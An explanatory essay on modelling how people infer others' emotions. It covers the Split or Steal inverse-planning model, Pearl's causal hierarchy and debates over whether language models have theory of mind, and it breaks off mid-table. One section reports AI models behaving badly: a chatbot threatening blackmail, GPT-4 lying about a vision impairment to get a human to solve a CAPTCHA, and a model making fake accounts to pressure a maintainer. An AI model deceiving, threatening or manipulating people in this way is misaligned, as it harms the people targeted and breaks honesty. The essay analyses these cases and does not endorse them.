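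**P(w, q | a) ∝ P(a | w, q) × P(w, q)**

P(w, q) is the probability of each combination of weights and beliefs before anyone sees the choice. If Arthur's weights are known and the three beliefs are equally likely beforehand, the probability that he gave Bella a 70% chance rises from a third to about 74% after he splits. The full model updates the probabilities of the weights and the belief together, because generosity and trust can both explain why he split.

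### What the audience will think

Players on television may also split in order to look generous. Houlihan and colleagues represent this as a second-order preference: Arthur cares about what other people will conclude about his preferences. He has to predict what they would infer from each choice, which means that the model contains a second round of inverse planning inside the first. In the public version of the game, his expected utility is

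**EU_public(a) = EU(a) − r_money · v(pot · E[w_money | a]) + r_ahead · v(pot · E[w_ahead | a]) + r_behind · v(pot · E[w_behind | a])**

E[w_money | a] is how much the audience would think he cares about money after seeing him choose a, and the other two E terms work the same way. The weights r express how much he cares about each part of his reputation. The signs show that he wants to look considerate and unwilling to be taken advantage of (plus), but not greedy (minus). Multiplying by the jackpot means a choice reveals more about him when more money is at stake.

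This gives Arthur six weights and a belief, and the model infers all seven from a single choice. To see whether people make similar inferences, Houlihan and colleagues told participants what a player had chosen and asked them about his motives. Participants thought that a player who split cared less about money and about looking competitive than one who stole. They also thought he was more bothered by getting more than his partner and less bothered by getting less. The model's inferences were much the same. Its prior, P(w, q), came from the participants' ratings averaged over both choices, so the match is evidence about how people update their opinion of a player, not about where their initial opinion comes from.

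### Four ways to appraise an outcome

When Bella reveals her choice, the model works out how Arthur would appraise the result. It does so separately for money, being ahead and being behind. If U(a, b) is the utility of one of these when Arthur chooses a and Bella chooses b, and a′ and b′ are the choices they didn't make, the four appraisals are:

- **Achieved utility:** U(a, b), or how good the result is for him.
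- **Prediction error:** U(a, b) − EU(a), or how much better it is than he expected.
- **Counterfactual on the partner's choice:** q(b′) × [U(a, b′) − U(a, b)], or how much better it would have been if Bella had chosen differently. The model weights this by how likely Arthur thought that was.
- **Counterfactual on his own choice:** P(a′ | w, b) × [U(a′, b) − U(a, b)], or how much better it would have been if he had chosen differently. The weight is the probability that he would have done so, given his preferences and what he now knows about Bella.

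These formulas leave out some rescaling. The program undoes the logarithm in v before comparing utilities, then raises the size of each result to the power of 0.4 so that large sums don't outweigh everything else.

Arthur's reputation depends only on his own choice, so each part of it has just an achieved utility and a counterfactual about that choice. This gives six appraisals for reputation, and there are twelve for money and inequality. A nineteenth appraisal measures how far Bella's choice departed from what Arthur believed she would do.

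All of these use the weights and the belief that the model inferred from his choice. Two players can therefore appraise the same outcome differently if their preferences or beliefs differ. The lottery model didn't allow for this, because it predicted the same emotions for everyone who won the same prize on the same wheel.

### Two players who won nothing

A simplified example shows what difference this makes. The jackpot is $100,000. There are only two kinds of player, fair and greedy, and they are equally common. Fair players split with a probability of 0.8 and greedy ones with a probability of 0.2. Arthur splits, so the probability that he is fair is

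**P(fair | split) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8**

He thought there was a 0.7 probability that Bella would split too, so he expected to win 0.7 × $50,000 = $35,000. Bella steals, and he gets nothing. His prediction error, in dollars, is −$35,000.

If Bella had split, Arthur would have won $50,000. He gave that a 0.7 chance, so the weighted value of this counterfactual is $35,000. If he had stolen and Bella had still stolen, he would also have won nothing. The counterfactual on his own choice is therefore zero in money terms, however likely he was to choose differently. He lost the money because of what Bella did.

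Carl steals in another game with the same jackpot. He also believes there is a 0.7 probability that his partner will split, so he expects to win $70,000. His partner steals too, and Carl wins nothing.

| | Arthur split | Carl stole |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that he is fair | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Winnings | $0 | $0 |
| Expected winnings | $35,000 | $70,000 |
| Prediction error for money | −$35,000 | −$70,000 |
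| Extra winnings if the partner had split | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, weighted by his belief | $35,000 | $70,000 |
| Extra winnings if he had chosen differently | $0 | $0 |
| How far behind his partner he finished | $100,000 | $0 |
| How far behind if he had chosen differently | $0 | $100,000 |
| Probability of being fair if he had chosen differently | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If only money mattered, Carl would simply feel worse than Arthur, since he had expected twice as much. The rest of the table shows why their feelings should differ in kind. Arthur finished $100,000 behind someone who took advantage of his trust, which is a reason for envy and contempt. Carl finished level with his partner, but the audience now has good reason to think he is greedy. Splitting wouldn't have won him any money, but it would have saved his reputation. Participants in Houlihan and colleagues' study did expect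 more envy and contempt from players in Arthur's position, and more guilt from players in Carl's.

Both men are given the same belief to keep the arithmetic simple, but players who steal usually trust their partners less. If Carl had put the chance at 0.4, he would have expected $40,000, and his partner's choice would have surprised him less than Bella's choice surprised Arthur.

### From appraisals to twenty emotions

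The model still needs to know what "envy" or "relief" means in terms of appraisals. Houlihan and colleagues could have written definitions by hand, as some earlier programmers did, but they chose to learn them from people's predictions. They told 554 people how various games had ended, with jackpots between $2 and $207,365, and asked how strongly the player would feel each of 20 emotions. The strength of an emotion k, on a scale from 0 to 1, is roughly

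**strength_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−x_k)), where x_k = 0.4 · Σ_j β_jk ψ_j + c_k**

The ψ_j are the 19 appraisals, c_k is a starting level for emotion k, and β_jk is how much appraisal j raises or lowers that emotion. The outer function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure chooses the values that make people's answers most probable, but pushes each β towards zero unless the data support an effect, so each emotion ends up depending on fairly few appraisals.

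Gratitude rises when a player wins money, and rises further when she wins more than she expected. It is stronger if her partner could have taken advantage of her and didn't, especially if she cares about not finishing behind. Players who want to look like fierce competitors feel less gratitude. Envy depends largely on finishing further behind than expected and on how much better off the player would have been if her partner had chosen differently. Each of the 20 emotions had a different mix of factors, though the method didn't require this.

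The fitting also uses correlations between emotions. For each game, the program simulates 3,000 players with different preferences and beliefs. An observer who thinks that Arthur hates finishing behind will expect him to be both more envious and more embarrassed, so the recipes have to reproduce both these correlations and the averages.

With these recipes, the model can explain why Arthur is envious. Changing Bella's choice to "split" and rerunning the calculation, with the preferences and belief inferred from Arthur's choice held fixed, removes most of his envy because he is no longer behind. Keeping Bella's original choice but setting w_behind to zero removes the appraisals that produce most of the envy, even though he loses just as much money. Arthur is envious because Bella stole and because he minds finishing behind, and the model can show what each of these contributes. It can also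 predict which remarks would help. Telling Arthur that he couldn't have won the money anyway wouldn't change his envy, since it doesn't come from that counterfactual.

Houlihan and colleagues focused on prediction and did not test explanations of this kind. They chose prediction because, they argued, reasoning forward from causes makes explanation and planning possible. In their 2018 review, Ong and colleagues had listed counterfactual reasoning about emotions among the abilities that researchers had yet to model. The model can produce such explanations, but nobody has compared them with the ones people give.

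### How closely the predictions match

To test the predictions, Houlihan and colleagues made up 20 new players, each with a photograph and a short description, such as "Retired waitress" or "Software engineer at Google". One group of people judged what each player cared about and believed, given the player's choice. A separate group of 1,512 people predicted the player's emotions after different outcomes. The model started from the first group's judgements and used the recipes it had already learned.

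The researchers measured agreement with the concordance correlation. Like an ordinary correlation, it is 1 for a perfect match, but it also drops when the predictions are too high, too low or too spread out. They then removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. In the table below, the column for differences between players compares how the predictions for each player departed from those for players in general.

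| Version of the model | All predictions | Differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Without inverse planning | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| With money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

In the version without inverse planning, the simulated players choose at random, so their motives can't be inferred from their choices. This version was noticeably worse at predicting envy, relief, gratitude, pride and joy, and it couldn't capture surprise at all. Participants thought that players were most surprised when they had split and their partner had stolen. The full model reproduces this because it infers that players who split usually trusted their partners. A model that can't infer beliefs from choices has no basis for predicting that betrayal would surprise Arthur more than Carl.

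The money-only version keeps only the achieved utility and the prediction error for money, which makes it similar to the lottery model. It largely failed on envy, guilt, gratitude and respect. It also did badly on joy, which the lottery model had predicted well. For the same jackpot, participants expected a player who had split and taken half to feel about as much joy as one who had stolen and taken all. A formula that depends only on winnings can't predict this. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of social preferences, because this version also lacks the counterfactuals about money and uses two appraisals instead of 19.

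The overall scores are less impressive than they look. Most people expect winners to be happy and losers to be unhappy, so even a model that ignores motives scores 0.762. Predicting the differences between players who had the same outcome is a harder test. For example, people thought that the software engineer cared more than a city councilman about not finishing behind, even when both had split. The model and the people who judged the players' emotions therefore both predicted more envy from the engineer after a betrayal. The model's score of 0.439 on these differences leaves a lot unexplained, but part of the shortfall comes from observers disagreeing with each other, and the model did better on the players they agreed about.

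This is good evidence that people's predictions depend on what they think a player wants and believes. It's weaker evidence that only a causal model could make such predictions, because both alternatives were cut-down versions of the same model, and a quite different system trained on the same ratings might have done as well. For the new players, the model also relied on judgements people had supplied, such as that an engineer would mind finishing behind, and calculated only what followed from them.

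### What observers expect and what players feel

The model's most important limit is that it predicts what observers think players will feel. Houlihan and colleagues say that they did not test whether the observers were right. A score of 1 would mean that the model perfectly reproduced the observers' expectations, including any mistakes.

Some of those mistakes are systematic. Saxe and Houlihan point out that people tend to assume others share their own desires and values, and to underestimate how well others cope with and recover from bad events. A model fitted to observers' judgments would reproduce these errors. It might predict that the gambler will stay miserable longer than he does, or that a player who doesn't much care about money will be devastated to lose it.

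A wrong prediction can also affect how somebody reads a face. Houlihan (2022) argues that what people expect a person to feel guides how they interpret that person's expression. People guessing from silent *Golden Balls* clips made this kind of error when they mistook players who had both stolen for players who had shared the money. Saxe and Houlihan nevertheless see an advantage in combining predictions with expressions. Predictions from events are precise but biased, whereas expressions are vague but less biased, so an expression can show that a prediction was wrong.

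To learn how the players themselves felt, researchers would have to ask them and fit the recipes to their answers. The rest of the model could stay the same, but it would then be a theory of emotion rather than a theory of what people believe about emotion. Researchers would also need to check the inferred motives, since a player may have split for reasons no observer thought of.

### Variables chosen by hand

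Houlihan and colleagues decided in advance that players might care about money, inequality and reputation, and that they choose according to the softmax rule. The model has no variable for a promise, so if Arthur split because he had promised his children he would, the model will attribute his choice to fairness, trust or a wish to look good. A person could easily add the variable, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

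The researchers reply that leaving out such variables has drawbacks too. A system trained to predict emotions directly from choices and winnings would not explain why those facts matter to anyone. If they had instead asked people to rate the appraisals, the model would not show how people arrive at them. They also built in general operations, such as comparing a result with what the player expected, and used data to determine how these combine into each emotion. They expect that programs will eventually be able to learn the variables too, given some general assumptions about minds and experiments designed for the purpose.

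That reply is a convincing defence of the research method. The aim was to find out how people reason, and when a model has named parts, researchers can remove one and see what fails. The reply is less reassuring for anyone who wants to build a machine that understands people, because choosing the variables is a large part of that understanding. In Split or Steal, researchers who knew the game well chose the variables before the program ran.

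A related problem is that the study relies on a single game. Houlihan and colleagues chose Split or Steal because its rules are short and economists had already studied how people play such games, yet it still produces strong and varied emotions. They acknowledge that what the model learns about an emotion depends on the situations it covers. Participants found nearly every ending surprising, so the data contained little information about what makes people more or less surprised. Hope and fear are missing because the researchers asked only about feelings after the result. Guilt towards a stranger on a game show may also have different causes from guilt towards a sister.

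Houlihan and colleagues note that the concern for inequality should carry over to many other dealings between two people. The rest is harder to transfer, because everyone watching Split or Steal knows a player's two options and the exact payoff of each of the four possible endings. For the woman whose friend betrayed her, a researcher, or perhaps a language model, would have to work out what the friend could have done instead, what the woman had expected of her and which of the many things the woman cares about were at stake before the calculation could start.

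## Whether causes can be learned from text and observation alone

Researchers listed the variables for Split or Steal, but nobody has done this for friendship. People have written about friendship for centuries, though, in novels, letters and advice columns, and developers train language models on much of that writing. A language model might have learned from it that betrayal hurts more when it comes from someone you trusted, or only that the words "betrayed", "trusted" and "hurt" often appear close together. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a way to state this difference precisely.

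### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels:

- **Association:** P(y | x), the probability of y in cases where an observer sees x.
- **Intervention:** P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody sets x from outside.
- **Counterfactual:** P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened instead.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Justin Tiehen explains the levels with an example from Murcia, Spain. Church records from 1600 to 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the town's church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records don't think the prayers worked. Droughts made people pray, and long dry spells in that region also tended to end in rain. The diagram is therefore prayer ←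 drought → rain, not prayer → rain.

Seeing the church pray is a good reason to expect rain. But someone who decides to pray for rain doesn't make it more likely, because praying doesn't produce a drought. In symbols, P(rain | prayer) is higher than P(rain), while P(rain | do(prayer)) equals P(rain). An example of a counterfactual question is whether it would have rained on a particular day in 1700 if the church had not prayed.

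People mostly apologise to those they have offended, so apologies and anger tend to occur together, even if apologies usually reduce anger. A system that had learned only this association might advise an offender not to apologise.

An association can even point in the opposite direction from the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, for which doctors usually prescribe a drug. The drug saves resistant patients and kills the others. Among patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everybody took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looks good because doctors mostly give it to the people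 it helps. Jokes could appear to relieve sadness for the same reason, if friends only tell them to people who seem able to take them.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is almost universal. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that for almost every system in which each variable depends on other variables and on unobserved background factors, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. However many observations someone collects, a different set of mechanisms could have produced the same ones but would respond differently to an intervention. "Almost every" here means that a system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

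The theorem also applies to the step from interventions to counterfactuals, which matters for explaining a particular person's feelings. Suppose an experiment finds that half of people are sad after hearing a piece of advice, and half are sad without it. The advice may affect nobody, or it may upset half of people and cheer up the other half, who would have been sad without it. Both possibilities give the same averages, so a larger experiment of the same kind won't distinguish them. But if a woman heard the advice and is now sad, she would have been sad anyway under the first possibility and fine without the advice under the second. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's framework, computing a counterfactual requires a model of how each outcome depends on its causes, or at least some properties of such a model.

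Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that causal inference is impossible. Observations can answer causal questions when combined with assumptions, some of them mild. For example, if people plan picnics without checking the forecast, rain and picnic plans will be unrelated across many towns and days, but they will tend to go together among disappointed people. This pattern suggests that rain and plans both lead to disappointment. If disappointment led to either of them, or if one led to the other, rain and plans would normally be related in the whole population too. The inference assumes that no important common cause is missing from the data and that no two effects cancel out exactly.

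### Tiehen's argument

Tiehen uses Pearl's levels to argue that language models have no theory of mind. His argument has three premises:

- No person or machine can learn causal relations from associations alone. A learner has to start with some causal assumptions.
- Language models start without causal assumptions and learn only associations, such as which word is likely to come next.
- Theory of mind is a causal theory, with clauses such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".

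It follows that language models don't understand causation, and therefore don't have a theory of mind. Tiehen adds that they can't have concepts such as belief or pain either. He illustrates this with a toy theory in which bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn what the words mean from their places in this chain, but only if they already knew what "causes" means, because the definitions depend on it.

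Tiehen also argues that language models can't assert, request or promise anything, because these acts require an intention to affect what a listener thinks. If a church in Murcia used a chatbot to answer prayer requests, the chatbot could produce "Please God, make it rain" whenever somebody mentioned a drought. On his view it still wouldn't be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might hear the words and respond.

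This argument doesn't apply to all machines, since Pearl thinks programmers could get round the problem by supplying causal assumptions, as Houlihan and colleagues did for Split or Steal. On his view, having a body wouldn't be enough, because he suspects that most animals never get beyond association even though they act on the world. Tiehen accepts that his argument, if it works, shows that language models don't understand how ordinary physical objects behave.

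Tiehen takes the premise about associations from Pearl without defending it at length, and acknowledges that it is controversial. The causal hierarchy theorem supports most of it, but a learner's starting assumptions don't have to include an explicit concept of cause. Every neural network learns some patterns more easily than others, and Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that such tendencies may be enough for many practical tasks. It is unknown whether they are enough for modelling minds.

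The premise that theory of mind is a causal theory comes from theory-theory. Tiehen sets simulation theory aside and invites readers who prefer it to treat his conclusion as conditional on theory-theory. The premise that language models learn only associations is the easiest of the three to dispute.

### Words and the states behind them

Language models often answer questions like the one about Sally correctly, so Tiehen needs another explanation. He proposes that they learn how mental words go together. People need a theory to infer mental states from behaviour because those states are hidden, but in the sentence "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as the word "crying". A language model can learn that the two words often occur together and use this to predict the next word, without inferring anything about Joanna. If children could read other people's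 pain as plainly as words on a page, Tiehen writes, they would never need a causal theory of mind.

The proposal works best for texts that name the mental state, which many don't. In the scene with the mother and daughter behind the jammed door, Bommana and colleagues left out all the emotion words, so a reader had to infer the mother's fear from what she believed about the noise. Tiehen could reply that "thump" and "hallway" often appear in frightening stories, but that wouldn't explain why the same thump relieved the daughter.

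Networks trained on sequences can also learn about things that don't appear in the sequences. Richens and Everitt describe a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never saw a board, yet it developed an internal record of where the pieces were. When the researchers altered this record, the model's predictions changed to fit the new position, even when that position couldn't occur in its training games. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, argue more generally that critics who infer from a simple training task that a model can only have memorised patterns misunderstand how optimisation works.

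So predicting text doesn't limit a network to facts about words, but it doesn't follow that language models have learned about minds in the same way. In Othello, the moves determine the position of every piece, whereas much of what a person thinks can't be determined from what they say and do.

Text also leaves out things that writers expect every reader to know. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a test in which a woman holds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. If the bag is transparent, she can see what is inside, but language models often answered as if the label had fooled her. Pi and colleagues found that many of these errors disappeared when the text spelled out what transparency implies. The models may have been able to represent her belief but failed to work out what she could see. A system with a camera might learn more easily what people can see through, but it wouldn't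 need to have been fooled by a label itself.

### What a reader can learn from other people's experiments

Much of what people write describes interventions. "I apologised and he hung up" reports an action and its result, and advice columns contain thousands of similar reports. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that such data are still interventional when a language model reads them, just as the data in a scientific paper are when a person reads it.

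One study tested whether a learner could learn to experiment by watching another agent do it. For each round, a program created five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured the effect on the others, then used the results to raise one of the variables as much as possible. The learner was a neural network trained only on records of these rounds to predict the expert's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

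In the training records, D never influenced E, directly or through other variables. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The learner now carried out its own interventions, discovered the link and used it to raise E almost as much as possible. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four shortcuts, two of which used only correlations. In further experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found that the learner had to intervene during the test rather than only observe.

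They also studied what explanations add. In one experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the actions and rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Some learners also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one of the features. When the researchers later separated the features, these learners chose by the one their explanations had mentioned, such as shape or texture. An explanation can settle a causal question that the rest of the data leave open. But the learner can't tell if the explanation is wrong, so a model that learned about emotions from people's explanations would probably pick up their misunderstandings too.

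Finally, they gave a version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could then use experiments to identify the third feature as the one that mattered, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

These results undermine the claim that a system trained on passive data can never get beyond association. They don't show that it can learn causes from associations, because the data contained experiments and the learner could run its own. The conclusion also depends on several conditions, which hold for other minds only in part:

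| Condition in the experiments | Does it hold for other minds? |
|---|---|
| The data contain interventions and their results | Partly. People describe what they said and what happened next, but they choose whom to say it to and which cases to write about. |
| The expert experiments thoroughly | Rarely. Most people try one remark and don't find out what another would have done. |
| The learner can intervene when it matters | Yes for a chatbot in conversation, which can ask questions and offer information. No for a system that only reads. |
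| A few variables with no feedback loops | No. Feelings can change how someone appraises an event, which then changes the feelings. |
| The learner sees the value of every variable (in the five-variable task) | No. It sees words and actions, but not beliefs and desires. |

Lampinen and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results extend to larger systems or to systems with feedback loops. They also expect active training to produce better causal strategies than passive training. Many developers already include some active training, in which a language model writes answers and is then adjusted according to how people rate them. The model acts and its training depends on the result, so Tiehen's premise doesn't describe such models accurately. However, a rating shows whether someone liked an answer, which is much less informative than knowing what they believed or felt.

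### What it takes to cope with change

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions after enough different changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. They measure decision quality by regret, which is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible agent. If regret is zero, one can reconstruct the whole causal model of everything that affects the agent's success from its choices. If regret is small, the reconstruction has errors of roughly proportional size and may miss weak causal links.

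The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. In a simplified case, an agent has to bet on whether a woman is upset. It hears that, with probability q, somebody has made her friend reveal her secret, and that otherwise somebody has given her a drug that keeps her calm. The best bet is "upset" once

**q × P(upset | do(friend reveals secret)) > 0.5**

If the agent switches from "calm" to "upset" at q = 0.625, it is betting as if the probability that the revelation upsets her is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. An observer can work this out from the bets alone. Other combinations of changes reveal the other links in the same way, including links between variables the agent can't see.

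Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to find out which symptoms still indicate danger. To judge the patients' risks well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent has to cope with a wide range of changes to every variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of those changes. It is told which change occurred, but this doesn't weaken the result, since an agent that can cope without being told can also cope when told. Its decisions must not affect the outcome through the environment. For example, the theorem covers betting on a woman's mood but not comforting her, which is meant to change her mood. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal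 world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), deals with decisions that do affect the environment.

No person or machine copes with every possible change in other people's minds. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with only some changes to have learned part of the causal model. For example, someone may know well how trust and surprise affect anger but predict grief poorly.

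The theorem doesn't settle the dispute about language models because it assumes robust performance, which they may not have. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however strong the incentive. If Tiehen is right about the data, language models should make systematic mistakes when one relevant fact changes. If their predictions change correctly across many such cases, their training must have supplied the causal information. Researchers can check this by measuring how coherent a model's answers are. Even a perfect score would establish only knowledge of interventions, because the theorem doesn't cover counterfactuals about a particular person.

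### Whether language models use psychology on people

Tiehen also argues from how language models behave outside tests. He says theory of mind is so useful that a model that had it would use it constantly. A language model that understood physics still couldn't stack blocks, because it has no arms, but one that understood minds could influence its users with words. He would expect such a model to make threats and pleas, ask unprompted questions and trade information for things it wanted.

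Tiehen isn't convinced by the apparent examples of language models lying or threatening blackmail to achieve their goals. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but then did nothing. GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep machines out. Tiehen agrees with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell that GPT-4 acted less independently than news reports suggested. He grants that if models regularly seemed to behave this way, it would be much better evidence of theory of mind than any test score.

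*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute published an account in October 2026 of a language model making fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. This is close to the behaviour Tiehen said he would expect, and it makes his premise hard to maintain as a general claim. It is weaker evidence that the model had a theory of mind, because a model could copy a tactic from descriptions of past scams without working out what the target would believe.

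Even if chatbots never threatened users, that would not be a strong reason to doubt that models understand people. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and few people approve of threats, so a chatbot that understood its users perfectly might still never threaten them. It might use its understanding in less noticeable ways, such as leaving out what a user already knows.

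### Why behaviour does not identify beliefs and desires

Even a system with enough data about how people behave in every situation, including after interventions, would still have to work out what they believe and want. Suppose a guest refuses a slice of cake. He may dislike cake, or he may like it but think this slice has spoiled. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand and each would make him refuse 90% of the time, the refusal leaves them equally likely. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, because the data don't single out one of the competing models.

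The host can learn more by telling the guest that she baked the cake that morning. Suppose a guest who dislikes cake would now accept with probability 0.1, out of politeness, and a guest who had thought it was spoiled would accept with probability 0.8. If he accepts, the probability that he had thought it was spoiled rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If he refuses again, the probability that he dislikes cake rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. The remark works because, if he trusts the host, it changes his belief about the cake but not his taste.

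A model trained only on text about refusals could do no better than 50%. It could do better with stories in which someone reassures the guest, and better still if it could talk to him.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about its beliefs when the observer knows what it wants and can assume that it chooses well. In one example, a medical AI knows the exact effects of two treatments on its usual patients, but then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models would fit everything the AI has done so far but favour different treatments for the new patients. Its past behaviour narrows the advantage it could see in one treatment over the other to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

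The problem gets much worse without the assumption that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and false beliefs. If π stands for everything the person would do in every situation, an explanation of their behaviour is any pair for which

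**p(R) = π**

For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores R and always produces π. So even complete knowledge of what the guest would do after every possible remark is compatible with his wanting anything at all. If he refuses the cake at first and accepts it once he hears that it is fresh, these explanations all fit:

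| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To eat cake without getting ill | Sensibly, but he thought the cake was spoiled |
| To avoid cake and get ill | He always does the opposite of what would get him what he wants |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed rule about when to refuse and when to accept |
| To refuse at first and accept after hearing that it is fresh | He does whatever he wants at that moment |

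Only the explanation in the top row seems sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't single it out by its simplicity, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The explanation in which he wants the opposite needs only two extra minus signs, one for the wants and one for the planner. The bottom two are among the simplest possible, because a program can construct them directly from the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify exactly how and when the person is biased. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes it longer than the absurd ones.

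People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Inverse planning includes one of these assumptions, that people choose more or less rationally. The host's remark about the cake, like any other remark, is informative only under that assumption.

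A machine would need similar assumptions, but it might be able to learn them from text, which contains people's explanations of behaviour as well as descriptions of it. Those explanations reflect assumptions that people share. For example, writers say that a guest refused cake because he thought it was off, and hardly ever that he wanted to be ill and failed. A language model that learns to explain people as other people do would learn to prefer the same kinds of explanation. It would also learn common errors, such as underestimating how well others recover from bad events. Its assumptions would come from the people who wrote the text, whereas a person may also get them from having a mind of their own.

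## What tests and internal measurements show about language models

To test whether a language model has a causal model of other minds, researchers can ask it questions that differ in one relevant fact, or alter the numbers it computes internally, and see whether its answers change. Most of the models tested in these ways date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models can probably do what these could, but may not have the same failures.

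### Working out the missing part of a story

Amy is applying to college. She wants to go to the local state college, not the private one her parents prefer, and she thinks she can influence the decision. The state college rejects her and the private one accepts her. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, built 1,280 questions from stories like this one. In simplified form, Amy's story follows this causal diagram:

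**outcome + what she wants + how much control she feels → emotion**

Each of the three causes has two possible values, so every story has eight versions. The researchers hid one of the four parts and asked for it, such as how Amy feels or which college she wanted. If she had wanted the private college, the same two letters would have made her happy. A system that only linked "rejected" with sadness would get that version wrong.

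Ten stories varied what the person wanted and how much control they felt, and ten others varied whether the person felt safe and whether they had expected the outcome. Half of the questions also included a computer-generated face showing the emotion. A language model wrote the pieces of each story by filling in the diagram, which didn't require it to work out how anyone felt.

Gandhi and colleagues asked 567 people the questions, with about 20 people answering each one. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. For questions without faces, the table shows how often one person chose the answer that most of the others chose, and how often a model chose the majority answer.

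| What had to be inferred | Agreement among people | A model's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (stories about goals and control) | 64.0% | 62.3% (Claude) |
| Outcome (stories about goals and control) | 91.7% | 87.0% (Claude) |
| Outcome (stories about safety and expectation) | 76.1% | 89.2% (Claude) |
| What the person wanted | 86.1% | 88.6% (GPT-4) |
| Whether the person felt in control | 72.8% | 86.8% (Claude) |
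| Whether the person felt safe | 70.3% | 60.9% (Claude) |

Guessing would score 25% on emotions, which had four options, and 50% on everything else.

In three of the six rows, the model matched the majority more often than a typical person did. A system can do this without understanding Amy better than people do, because if 73% of people give the most common answer, a system that always gives that answer scores 100%. The scores also measure agreement with observers, as in the *Golden Balls* studies, so they don't show how people in these situations would feel.

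Asking the models to reason step by step raised their agreement with people by 6.9 percentage points on average. But when Wu and colleagues tested emotion recognition from clips, extra text before the answer mostly lowered scores. Written reasoning may help more when a model infers an emotion from its causes than when it reads one from a face.

When Claude inferred the outcome from the emotion and the appraisals, adding a face that showed the same emotion lowered its agreement from 87.0% to 73.1%. This doesn't fit the idea of a coherent causal model, because extra consistent evidence shouldn't make an inference worse. Gandhi and colleagues also scored each question separately, so a model could do well at predicting emotions from goals and at inferring goals from emotions without using the same knowledge for both.

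### Whether predictions and inferences fit together

Muchovej and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's predictions about what a person will do are consistent with its inferences about why he did it. For example, someone who expects Jason to cross a room only to avoid oranges should conclude, on seeing him cross it, that he was avoiding oranges. In their "ContainerWorld", Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open for each of the 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and desires, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

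GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with those of a rule-based program that combined Jason's beliefs, his desires and the distance he had to walk. They agreed less well with those of programs that ignored one or more of these factors. This looks like theory of mind, although the test was easy in one respect because "box" was the right answer 85% of the time.

Muchovej and colleagues then turned the same problem into "MovieWorld", set at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Waiting takes the place of walking, and every question has an exact counterpart in ContainerWorld. If a single causal model produced the answers, those from one world should predict those from the other almost perfectly. The correlations were mostly much lower:

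| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
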